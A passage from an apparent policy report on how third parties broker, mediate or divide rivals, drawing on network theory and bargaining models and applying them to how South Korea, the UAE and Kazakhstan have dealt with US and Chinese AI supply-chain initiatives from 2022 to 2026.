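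Bridges lasted longer for bankers who had more experience with them. Experience also seems to help people notice structural holes. In one experiment that Burt describes, college students had to learn who knew whom in a small network, and their most common mistake was to remember two unconnected people as connected. In another, business students learned such a network faster if they had worked in a job that exposed them to structural holes.

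Even when a bridge lasts, it becomes less valuable as others build their own. Burt expected the first bridge across a hole to be worth the most and the value to drop steeply with the next few. He thought the advantage might still persist if culture or technology kept the two groups apart, or if information went out of date so quickly that there was always something new to carry.

Ryall and Sorenson (2007), in *Brokers and Competitive Advantage*, worked out mathematically when a broker can count on a profit. In their two-stage model, the parties first make their moves and then bargain over what they have produced. With the network fixed, the broker has an advantage only if nobody else can provide the same connections or create the same value. The broker also has to connect more than two parties and be free to change whom it deals with.

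Having two clients does not guarantee a broker a share of the deal between them. Suppose a deal is worth 10 and needs the broker, A and B. Any of the three can stop it, so the broker might end up with anything from 0 to 10. If there is a third client, D, and the broker can make the same deal with any two of the three, the broker can leave out whoever asks for too much. The clients then undercut each other, and the broker can keep nearly everything. But if A and B are the only clients and a second broker can also connect them, the two brokers undercut each other and A and B keep the 10.

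A mediator between two rivals is in the same position as the broker who needs both A and B. Simmel's third with two suitors needs only one of them, and they have to outbid each other. A third party with something to sell to either of two rivals therefore has more bargaining power than one that can only help them reach an agreement. Ryall and Sorenson also let the parties choose their own connections, and found that profitable brokerage then arose only under narrow assumptions.

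In *Dynamics of Networks if Everyone Strives for Structural Holes* (2008), Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt asked what would happen if everybody followed Burt's advice. In their model, each person tries to lower their own constraint by adding and dropping links. Most of the stable networks, in which nobody wants to make a further change, give everyone about the same benefit. A typical stable network has two groups of similar size, with each person linked to everyone in the other group and to nobody in their own.

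The smallest balanced case is four people in a ring, each linked to two neighbours who are not linked to each other. Each has a constraint of 0.5, so no one has an advantage, and no one gains by changing their links. Anyone who drops a link is left with a single contact and a constraint of 1. If two people on opposite sides of the ring form a link, their constraint rises to about 0.84, because both their other contacts are already linked to the new one.

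With only three people, inequality can last. The broker has a constraint of 0.5 and the two contacts have 1 each, but linking to each other would raise theirs to 1.125, so by this measure they stay apart. A broker with four separate contacts is less secure, since any two of them can reduce their constraint from 1 to about 0.95 by linking. The finding that advantages even out therefore applies mainly to larger networks, and less to a triangle of powers.

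In practice a broker between two great powers may have many competitors, and constraint is a poor measure of how they affect its position. Suppose five countries each have links with both rivals and none with one another. Each of the five scores 0.5, the same as if it were the only go-between, even though it is now easy to replace. Each rival scores 0.2, because it has five separate countries to choose from. Burt's formula would therefore not reflect how easily a broker can be replaced, the condition that mattered most to Ryall and Sorenson.

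### From managers to states

Network research on states mostly uses methods that sociologists developed for people and organisations. *Network Analysis for International Relations* (Hafner-Burton, Kahler and Montgomery, 2009) describes three kinds of power a state can draw from a network. It can have access, through many strong ties that bring in resources and information. It can be a broker between others. Or it can have exit options, meaning it could leave without losing much. Exit options sometimes give a weakly connected state more leverage than a central one.

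Most states with good access are not brokers. Two of the three researchers had found that states with many links in the network of preferential trade agreements were more likely to impose economic sanctions on others. Those states had more ways to hurt a partner and more alternatives if a relationship went bad, even if their partners were all in touch with one another. A country can likewise have strong ties to both the United States and China without acting as a go-between.

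The mechanisms that depend only on the pattern of links should apply to states too. A go-between will lose most of its control, as Pakistan did, when the two sides open a direct line, and it will have little to bargain with if several other governments could do the same job.

The numbers in Burt's studies do not apply to great-power rivalry, so nobody can say how much influence a state would gain by lowering its constraint by ten points. Burt could compare hundreds of managers who worked under the same rules, whereas there are few great-power triangles and each is different. Montgomery (2025), in *Relationally Challenged*, says the study of international relations has only recently taken up social network analysis again.

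The holes between rival governments also often have a different cause. Managers in separate units mainly lacked the time or occasion to talk, whereas rival governments watch each other closely, but distrust or a deliberate decision keeps them apart. Burt (2015) discusses holes that become harder to cross because each group has stereotypes and stories about the other, and notes that the usual network models ignore this. The constraint formula doesn't distinguish two enemies from two strangers. Yet a broker between strangers may only need to introduce them, while one between enemies has to persuade each side that the other's message is genuine and that the broker is not working for the other side.

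The biggest difference may be who rewards the broker. Burt's managers got their raises from an employer that gained when its units worked together, so a manager could be rewarded for solving a problem between two departments even if neither was grateful. States have no employer, so a government that helps two rivals cooperate has to get its reward from the rivals themselves or from the results of their cooperation.

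## Models of when mediation and division pay, 2003–2015

A mediator is useful to two rivals only if they believe what the mediator says. From 2003, political scientists and economists modelled this credibility problem mathematically, and others worked out what it takes to keep two parties from cooperating. Their models assume that every party calculates its own advantage and knows that the others do too.

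### Why rivals ignore a mediator who only wants peace

Two states can end up in a war that neither wanted because one misjudges the other's willingness to fight rather than give way. A mediator might prevent this by warning one side that the other is willing to fight. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Kydd asked when that side would have reason to believe the warning.

In his model, two players divide something worth 1. Player 1 is content with its present share but does not know whether player 2 is willing to fight for more. A mediator with some information about player 2 advises player 1, which then makes a single offer. Player 2 accepts the offer or fights. Economists call this kind of advice cheap talk because it does not directly affect either player's payoff and binds nobody.

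Kydd illustrates the model with a set of values. Player 1 holds 0.6 and player 2 holds 0.4. Player 1 has a 40 per cent chance of winning a fight, which would cost it 0.3, so fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to it. Player 2 wins 60 per cent of the time, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. If the cost is below 0.2, player 2 would rather fight than keep its present share. The mediator gets a hint about whether player 2 is resolved (cost below 0.2) or weak (cost above 0.2), and the hint is right 60 per cent of the time. Kydd's formulas then give these results:

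| What player 1 believes from the mediator | Share player 1 tries to keep | Risk of conflict if the hint was "resolved" | Risk of conflict if the hint was "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 is resolved | 0.42 | 5% | 3% |
| Nothing | 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
| Player 2 is weak | 0.50 | 30% | 20% |

The risk of conflict is lowest if player 1 believes that player 2 is resolved, because player 1 then concedes more. This is true whatever the hint was, so a mediator who cares only about preventing conflict would always say that player 2 is resolved. Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores the mediator and tries to keep 0.45, even when the warning is true.

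A mediator who shares player 1's interests, by contrast, loses when player 1 concedes needlessly. It has a reason to admit that player 2 looks weak, so player 1 can believe it when it says player 2 looks strong. In the example, suppose the mediator also loses 0.3 from conflict. It will be honest if it cares between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much about player 1's share as player 1 does. A mediator that cared less would exaggerate the danger, and one that cared more would hide it to stop player 1 from conceding. A mediator that lost only 0.1 from conflict would need much less bias, between 0.26 and 0.46.

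Kydd writes that mediation makes conflict less likely in his model, but his formulas give that result only for some values. In the example, the two hints are equally likely, so the average risk is (5 + 20)/2 = 12.5 per cent with an honest mediator and (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5 per cent without one. Player 1 gains slightly because its offers fit its opponent better, but peace is no more likely. If player 2's cost could be as high as 0.6, player 1 would be less generous to begin with, and an honest mediator would reduce the risk from 25 per cent to about 22.

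Kydd applies the argument to two wars. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri, the Argentine leader, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give the same warning even if he had thought the British were bluffing.

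In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, Russian officials told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. He accepted NATO's terms. In Kydd's view, Russia had no reason to exaggerate the threat because it was on Serbia's side. But Milošević had also been through a long bombing campaign, and Kydd cites a scholar who doubts both that Russia still shared Serbia's aims and that the invasion threat mattered.

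Suitable mediators are rare because people who know one side well often come to sympathise with it. Haig could judge the British because he had dealt with their officials for years, but for the same reason he was no use to the Argentines. By this argument, Britain was well placed during the test ban talks to tell Washington what Moscow would refuse, but badly placed to do the reverse.

### Reassuring both sides

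Rivals who both want an agreement may fail to reach one if each fears the other will cheat. In *The Honest Broker* (2005), a draft of an article he published in 2006, Kydd studied whether a mediator can reassure them. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both do and 0 if neither does. A player who cooperates alone suffers a loss, and the player who exploits it gets an amount that only the exploiter knows in advance. If that amount is more than 1, the exploiter is untrustworthy, because it gains more from cheating than from cooperating. The mediator has evidence of how both players behaved in the past and tells each privately whether to trust the other.

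A simplified case shows what makes the mediator honest. Suppose A already trusts B, but B will cooperate only if the mediator vouches for A. The mediator gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If it also gets 0 when A cheats B, it has nothing to lose by vouching for A, however dubious A is, so B learns nothing from its word. Now suppose it loses 2 when A cheats B. If *q* is the chance that A is honest, the mediator expects to gain from vouching only when *q* − 2(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > 2/3, which gives B a reason to listen.

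Kydd calls a mediator like this exploitation averse, meaning that it would rather see no deal than one in which either side cheats the other. A mediator biased towards A would not mind A cheating, so it cannot credibly vouch for A. It could still be honest with A about B, but both sides need reassurance, so any such bias makes a single round of mediation fail.

Bias helps in the 2003 model and hurts in this one partly because the mediator's task has changed. A mediator persuading one side to concede needs only that side's trust, which a friend can have, but one building trust between two sides must be honest with both. Kydd adds that in 2003 he considered only mediators who shared one side's preferences or had none, leaving out those who prefer a compromise to either side's victory. He describes such a mediator as "in a sense biased towards both sides", much like Simmel's mediator with an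 equal stake in two camps. A mediator who only wants to avoid conflict fails in both models, and even one who prefers a compromise fails in the trust model if they fear war too much.

An AI safety agreement would involve both problems, but the trust problem looks harder because each government would worry that the other was secretly continuing what it had promised to stop. A third AI power that would be harmed if either country secretly gained a lead would have some of the preferences this model requires.

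A mediator can also have a reason to be honest if it wants to mediate again. In a repeated version of the model, the parties never again hire a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheated. This can keep a slightly biased mediator honest, but not a strongly biased one. One of Kydd's examples is the judges at medieval fairs who kept records of which merchants had broken their contracts. Another is local mediators in Central America, whom people trusted despite their ties to one side because they had to go on living there. Kydd contrasted these mediators with President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who would have gained enormously from a settlement between Israel and the Palestinians and was unlikely to get another chance of that size. He thought that states which specialise in mediation, such as the Scandinavian countries, could have a lasting reason to protect their reputations.

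### A mediator with no information of its own

Kydd assumed that mediators have information the parties lack. He noted that mediators could not get this information by asking each side, because a party that bluffs to its opponent will also bluff to a mediator who passes messages on. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) proved that this problem prevents a much wider range of mediators from succeeding.

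In their example, country 1 has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. The war's cost would be 0.1 for country 1 and either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, for country 2. Only country 2 knows which. Country 1 can safely demand half of the disputed good, which country 2 would accept in either case, or demand 0.9 of it, which country 2 would accept only if its cost is high. The larger demand has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.6, so country 1 makes it, despite a 50 per cent risk of war.

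If country 2's cost is high, it gets 0.1 by admitting this and 0.5 by convincing country 1 that the cost is low. It will therefore lie to any mediator whose report country 1 would believe. It loses nothing by being honest with a mediator who keeps the information secret or whom country 1 ignores, but then country 1 learns nothing and still demands 0.9.

Fey and Ramsay's theorem states that two sides can achieve by talking directly anything they could achieve through a mediator, provided that each side's secret is its own cost of war. It covers any bargaining procedure in which each side can choose war over a settlement. The result holds even if the mediator favours one side, peace or war, or meets the parties separately. The proof shows how the two sides could replace even a mediator that chooses its recommendations partly at random. Each side announces its cost and a random number between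 0 and 1. They add the two random numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the result to select a recommendation with the same probabilities as the mediator would have used. Neither side can rig the draw as long as the other's number is random.

The theorem does not apply to mediators who have their own sources of information. In 1990, during a crisis between India and Pakistan, the American official Robert Gates gave both governments evidence, drawn from US intelligence and war games, that neither would gain from fighting. Fey and Ramsay think this kind of mediation can work.

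In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) found that a mediator who knows only what the parties report can sometimes do better than direct talks. In their model, each side's strength is secret. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over. Two evenly matched sides can then expect 0.4 each from a war. A strong side fighting a weak one gets four-fifths of what is left, or 0.64, and the weak side gets 0.16. For these values, the model's formulas give the following best arrangements. In the column for direct talks, both sides announce their strength truthfully and at the same time.

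| | With a mediator | In direct talks |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal split | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Strong side gets 0.64 in 69% of cases, equal split in 31% | Strong side always gets 0.64 |
| Both strong | Equal split in 43% of cases, war in 57% | Equal split in 18% of cases, war in 82% |
| Overall risk of war | 14% | 21% |

The mediator hears both reports in private and sometimes proposes an equal split to a strong side that is facing a weak one. The strong side would refuse if it knew its opponent was weak, because it could get 0.64 by fighting. But the mediator also proposes equal splits to two strong sides, so a strong side that hears this proposal can infer only a 42 per cent chance that its opponent is weak. Fighting is then worth 0.42 × 0.64 + 0.58 × 0.4, or 0.5, the same as the offer, so it accepts.

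The risk of war between two strong sides deters weak ones from claiming to be strong. In direct talks, a side that claims to be strong gets 0.64 every time it faces a weak opponent, so bluffing is more tempting and the risk of war has to be higher to deter it. Hörner and colleagues also show that an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement would do no better than this mediator, and in the example the risk of war would again be 14 per cent.

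The two models disagree mainly because in one the sides hide how expensive war would be for them, and in the other they hide how strong they are. If country 1 learns that war would be expensive for country 2, it may demand more, but its own prospects in a war don't change. If a strong side learns that its opponent is weak, its prospects improve and it becomes more willing to fight. A mediator can help by hiding the weakness, which the parties cannot do while telling each other the truth.

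The mediator in *Mediation and Peace* must also be able to commit to leaving. When both sides claim to be strong, the mediator has to quit 57 per cent of the time and let them fight, even though an equal split would satisfy both. Otherwise every weak side would claim to be strong. In 2003 Kydd had objected to earlier models of this kind, arguing that a mediator who wants peace would not walk away from an available settlement. Hörner and colleagues offer evidence that real mediators value the ability to quit, but concede that without it mediation may be no better than direct talks.

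Both kinds of secret exist between AI powers. A country's progress toward a dangerous capability affects its strength, whereas the delay its leaders would tolerate is closer to a private cost. A mediator without its own intelligence sources could therefore help more with doubts about capability than about resolve, and it would need to be ready to leave.

### Mediation in the historical data

Hörner and colleagues cite figures showing that third parties mediated 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 per cent of those from 1990 onwards. Some studies of past disputes support Kydd's claim that a mediator's bias can help. Regan (2002) found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. In a study of mediation by state leaders between 1918 and 1988, Gelpi (1999) found that the side challenging the status quo did worse when it was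 allied with the mediator. This fits the idea that friends can talk each other into concessions. But many of the mediators were great powers, and Kydd admits that they may have used rewards and threats as well as advice.

Evidence on what the mediator knows is more consistent with Fey and Ramsay. An earlier study of 688 disputes had found that mediation helped. Fey and Ramsay reanalyzed the data, separating mediators who only carried information from those who did more, and found that the information carriers made no significant difference. They also describe an experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, in which 212 American students played Ecuador and Peru in a simulated border crisis. Agreements were more common with either kind of mediator than with none, but only mediators who could offer rewards and impose penalties shortened the crisis and left the players better off.

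In real crises, mediators choose their cases, and the parties choose whether to let them in. Mediation will look more effective than it is if mediators mostly enter disputes that are nearly settled, and less effective if they mostly enter the worst ones. Biased and neutral mediators probably also enter different disputes. Biased mediators tend to step in where they have allies or interests, while an international organisation may get the conflicts that no government wants to mediate. A simple comparison of their success rates would therefore partly reflect differences between the disputes.

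Savun (2008) tried to allow for this with a selection model, which estimates together whether mediation takes place and whether it succeeds. She measured a mediator's information by its diplomatic missions, trade and alliances with the parties. Fey and Ramsay report her predicted probabilities:

| Mediator's information | Mediation takes place | Mediation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.4% |
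| Low | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| High | 55.9% | 39.7% |

Savun found that well-informed mediators were far more likely both to take part and to succeed. But a country with embassies, trade and alliances in a region also has leverage there and often favours one side, so the results may reflect pressure and bias as well as information. A selection model corrects for the choice of cases only if its assumptions about unrecorded differences between disputes are right.

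An agreement may also not last. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without Peace?*, found that mediation made renewed conflict less likely in the short run but more likely in the long run, particularly when the mediator had used leverage. He explained that a mediator's rewards and pressure can make a settlement attractive, but that the parties may no longer want it once these fade. Part of the pattern could also arise because the parties who need a mediator may be the ones most likely to fight again. But the mechanism is plausible for an AI agreement that depended on a third country's subsidies or supplies, since the agreement would be in danger whenever that country stopped providing them.

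### The price of keeping two parties apart

A divider has an easier task than a mediator because it has to convince only one of the two parties. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), in *Divide and Conquer*, analyse division partly through the stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Suppose A and B each get 4 if both join an agreement. A party that stays out gets 3 whatever the other does, and a party that joins alone gets 0. In each cell, A's result comes first.

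| | B joins | B stays apart |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A stays apart | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both join if each expects the other to join, since 4 is more than 3, and both stay apart if each expects the other to stay apart, since 3 is more than 0. When A is unsure, joining is worth 4 times the probability that B joins and staying apart is worth 3, so A joins only if it thinks that probability is above 75 per cent. A and B have no conflict of interest, but they may still fail to cooperate because they do not trust each other.

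Now a third party offers A a bribe for staying apart. A would get 3 plus the bribe, so any bribe above 1 makes staying apart better for A even if B is certain to join. B sees this and stays apart too, because joining alone would bring it nothing. The third party has broken up the agreement for slightly more than 1, although A and B together have lost 2 before counting the bribe. Only B ends up worse off, because the third party did not need to bribe it too.

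The third party can even keep A and B apart without paying anything. Suppose it promises to pay A 1.1 only if B joins and A does not. A does better by staying apart whatever B does, getting 4.1 rather than 4 if B joins and 3 rather than 0 if B doesn't. B can see that A will stay apart and does the same. The third party then owes nothing, though A and B must believe that it would have paid.

Doubt about whether B will join reduces the bribe needed to keep A from joining. If A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B will join, joining is worth 3.2 to A, and a bribe of just over 0.2 is enough. If A's estimate falls below 75 per cent, no bribe is necessary. A third party can therefore also keep A from joining by spreading suspicion, as Kissinger tried to do with his warnings to Zhou Enlai.

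A and B can defend themselves by compensating each other. B gains 1 from the agreement, so it could offer A up to 1 to stay in. If A can rely on that offer, the third party must pay more than 2, the total A and B gain by cooperating, to outbid it.

The bribe has to match what cooperation is worth to the party that takes it. If an agreement brought each side 40 instead of 4, the third party would have to offer more than 37 to a side that was sure the other would cooperate. A middle power could hardly pay that much to either the United States or China if both thought a safety agreement would prevent a disaster. It would have a better chance of disrupting an agreement that one of them barely wanted, or that both doubted the other would keep.

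### A bribe that the ruler never pays

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, use a similar promise to explain how rulers with little support, such as Mobutu in Zaire and Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, robbed their countries for decades. In their model, two groups can remove the ruler only if they act together. If one group proposes this, the ruler can tax it heavily and offer the money to the other group as a bribe. The first group expects this and never makes the proposal, so the ruler exploits both groups without having to bribe either.

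Suppose each group earns 10 a year and the ruler takes 6 from each, while without him each would keep all 10. If group A calls for his removal, he can take A's entire 10 that year and give it to group B, which also keeps its own 10. B then gets 20 this year instead of 10, but only 4 instead of 10 in every later year. Whether B accepts depends on how much it cares about the future. If it values next year's income at 80 per cent of this year's, the year after at 80 per cent of that, and so on, losing 6 in every later year is equivalent to losing 6 × 0.8/0.2 = 24 now. B would refuse, since it gains only 10 from the bribe.

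The ruler could take no more than 2.5 a year from each group this patient and stay safe, because 2.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 10. Now suppose a foreign donor pays him 14 a year and would stop if he fell. He can add this to the bribe, which is then worth 24 to B, and take 6 from each group again. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise conclude that foreign aid, natural resource revenue and short-sighted opponents help such rulers.

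The ruler can make the group that proposes cooperation pay for the bribe, which a third state usually cannot do. A third AI pole cannot tax Washington to reward Beijing. If it controlled an essential input, such as chipmaking equipment, it might move supplies from one to the other. But that would hurt its own sales and might provoke retaliation from a much stronger country.

### Wedge strategies between states

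States that want to divide an alliance usually have to offer something. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, Crawford (2011) studied wedge strategies, such as Kissinger's towards China, which states can use to prevent or divide opposing alliances. He argues that the most effective method is selective accommodation, giving concessions to one potential enemy while opposing the other. It is often enough for the recipient to stay neutral.

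One of his cases is Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in 1939. That summer Britain and France were negotiating with Moscow for an alliance that would have threatened Germany with a war on two fronts. On 23 August Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact, with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them and assigned eastern Poland to the Soviet Union. Britain and France could not match this offer, because they had promised to defend Poland and the Poles would not let Soviet troops cross their territory. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September without having to fight the Soviet Union.

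Germany offered Stalin largely other countries' land, so it gave up little compared with what it stood to lose in a war on two fronts. Stalin also distrusted Britain and France, which had given way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia the year before without consulting the Soviet Union. In the stag hunt, a party with such doubts needs only a small bribe not to cooperate. The talks with Britain and France might therefore have failed anyway, so it is hard to say how much the German offer achieved.

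### When division fails or unites its targets

A concession may keep a state neutral only until another state offers more. Crawford's other case is Britain's attempt to keep Italy away from Germany in the late 1930s. Britain recognised the Italian conquest of Ethiopia in 1938, and Italy stayed out of the war in September 1939. Italy joined Germany in June 1940, when France was collapsing and the winning side seemed to have more to offer.

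Threats can bring their targets together. In 1905 Germany challenged French ambitions in Morocco, partly to show France that its new understanding with Britain was worthless. Britain supported France at the conference that followed, and British and French officers began to discuss fighting Germany together. The stag hunt suggests this happened because a threat to both parties reduces what each can expect from staying apart. If that payoff falls from 3 to 1, A will join as soon as it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that B will, and the bribe needed to stop a fully trusting A rises from 1 to 3.

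A divider that succeeds can also become more dangerous to the party it has rewarded. By the summer of 1940 Germany had defeated France, and in June 1941 it invaded the Soviet Union. Within three weeks Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to fight Germany together and not to make a separate peace.

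## Countries that bargain with both Washington and Beijing over AI, 2022–2026

South Korean companies make a large share of the world's memory chips, many of them in China with American machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Seoul then had to bargain with Washington over its own companies' factories in China. South Korea has mostly been trying to limit its losses from the quarrel between the two countries, rather than profit from it as Simmel's rejoicing third does.

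### South Korea's waivers

Washington gave way at first. Within days of announcing the controls, it exempted the Chinese plants of Korea's two big memory makers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, for a year. In October 2023 it tightened the controls but gave the Korean plants "validated end user" status. This effectively let SK hynix bring in American equipment indefinitely, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

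The waivers protected a lot of production. The figures below come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. NAND is memory that keeps its data without power, and DRAM is a computer's working memory.

| Plant | Share of the company's worldwide output | Investment in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | 40% of NAND | 465 billion won | +68% |
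| SK hynix, Wuxi | 40% of DRAM | 581 billion won | +102% |
| SK hynix, Dalian | 30% of NAND | 441 billion won | +52% |

In August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would end the waivers Seoul had won, which it had come to regard as a "Biden-era loophole". It ended them four months later, at the end of the year. The companies now need a new licence every year for limited quantities of certain equipment. The department also said it did not intend to license upgrades or extra capacity.

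Samsung and SK Hynix stayed in China anyway, because the AI boom had raised the price of even older memory chips. Reuters reported that Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant to a denser type of NAND and wants to make 5,000 wafers of it a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later (*Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, The Straits Times). Both companies said they were consulting Washington closely. Reuters could not find out how much of the equipment Washington had licensed.

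SK hynix then tried to trade investment in the United States for permission to expand in China. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to build two NAND plants in New York State for about $45 billion, which could eventually grow to $100 billion. To help pay for them, the company wants to fill an empty cleanroom in Dalian with American machines and sell what it makes there. Solidigm executives have met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix's $45 billion New York chip plan stalls*, which carries Reuters' account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed keen on the New York plants. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler still did not want more American tools in China for upgrades or expansion, though the department had not formally refused by early November.

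The two sides disagree about what counts as expansion. SK hynix says that equipping the cleanroom adds no capacity because it built the room in 2023. That interpretation is generous to the company, since the machines would increase the plant's output and it also wants to make more advanced chips there.

Washington wants the New York investment, which gives SK hynix some leverage. But the company is negotiating a separate 2027 licence just to keep the Dalian plant running. It cannot move the plant, and a refusal would hurt it long before losing the unbuilt New York factory hurt the United States.

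Beijing has tried to use the dispute. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee 2026) describes a commentary in China's state-run Global Times that urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee thinks the newspaper has an obvious motive but that its complaint has some merit, because Washington is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants. Still, Korean companies can hardly threaten to side with China, because their plants there depend heavily on etching tools from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

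South Korea also benefits from the controls, which hold back Chinese memory makers that compete with Samsung and SK hynix. This resembles Simmel's passive case, in which one rival benefits the third by hurting the other. But the benefit is limited even in NAND. Yangtze Memory Technologies, the main Chinese producer, had 38.5 per cent of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, while the Korean companies had lost share, partly because the controls made it hard for them to refit their plants.

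New American rules aimed at Chinese companies can also hurt Korean firms. In November 2026 the Commerce Department sharply narrowed a fast track that chipmakers used for orders from designers in third countries, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern that the change will harm Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging firms.

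### What the Emirates gave up for American chips

The United Arab Emirates had little chip industry to protect. It wanted to buy American chips and had money and energy to offer. It also had close ties with Chinese technology companies, and Washington feared that China would use these ties to get round the export controls. From late 2023, American companies needed a licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to the UAE.

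G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, chose the American side. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it could not work with both sides. G42 began phasing out Chinese hardware, and by early 2024 it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security.

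When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as their own.

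The headline figure of half a million chips a year is a poor measure of what the Emirates could count on. The licence that the Commerce Department announced for G42 in November 2025 allowed the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided that it met strict security and reporting requirements.

The Emirates profited from the rivalry, because Washington cared about G42's Chinese ties only because it was competing with China. But the chips also made up for a restriction that the same rivalry had produced, and American companies might well have come for the money and energy alone. The country could also trade away its Chinese ties only once. Simmel thought a third party had its advantage before it chose a side. Liljenberg's argument about the cost of switching suppliers applies here too, because once Abu Dhabi has filled its data centres with American hardware,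 it will find it much harder to threaten to buy Chinese hardware.

In January 2026 the United Arab Emirates became the ninth country to join Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains (Varghese, *Major move*). The minister who signed, Saeed Al Hajeri, expected faster American review of Emirati investments, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). He said membership gave access to technology many countries lacked, "but in a very structured way."

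### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals, energy and other inputs to AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, said in a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that he wanted American-led systems to become "the global default". He also accused opponents of using supply chains for political coercion.

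Pax Silica's early members were mostly American allies and partners with something to contribute, such as Japan, South Korea, Israel, Britain and Singapore. By late June 2026 the group also included India, the Netherlands, Germany, the European Union and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That month 35 countries signed a looser American statement on AI opportunity. Helberg also announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up members' shipments of valuable AI goods through Panama.

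China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members.

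WAICO's stated aims are to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, and to promote cooperation on governing it. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for people from developing countries. He also proposed to work on AI with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. Training helps countries with few AI engineers, but it does not replace advanced chips.

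### Belonging to both

Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO within three weeks. In October 2026 it was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Kazakhstan does not make the core technology it wants, so it needs suppliers on both sides. It also has large reserves of critical minerals, which the State Department mentioned when it welcomed the country to Pax Silica.

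Washington drafted an objection in a State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement. Reuters obtained the draft in August 2026. According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, it told the countries to "choose deliberately" and said that signing up to Pax Silica was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The draft also ruled out membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send the letter.

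The threat had little immediate effect. IntelliNews (2026) reported later that month that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were dismissing it. Both countries were hedging between the two powers. Uzbekistan, for example, had joined WAICO but also wanted closer cooperation with the United States.

Countries can hedge easily while membership requires little of them. Pax Silica is not legally binding, and a country can sign a declaration in Washington and an agreement in Shanghai without moving any chips. Membership also guarantees little, for the same reason. Outlook Business mentions shared investment opportunities for Pax Silica's members, but the Commerce Department still decides who gets American chips, and it can reward or punish a government without expelling it from any group.

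Most members have little room to play one group off against the other. Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and Russia and Belarus could hardly threaten to join Pax Silica. Countries with weaker commitments have more freedom, as Simmel's Centre Party did. Kazakhstan has such freedom, and it has brought two invitations, but so far there is no clear evidence that either power improved its offer to outbid the other.

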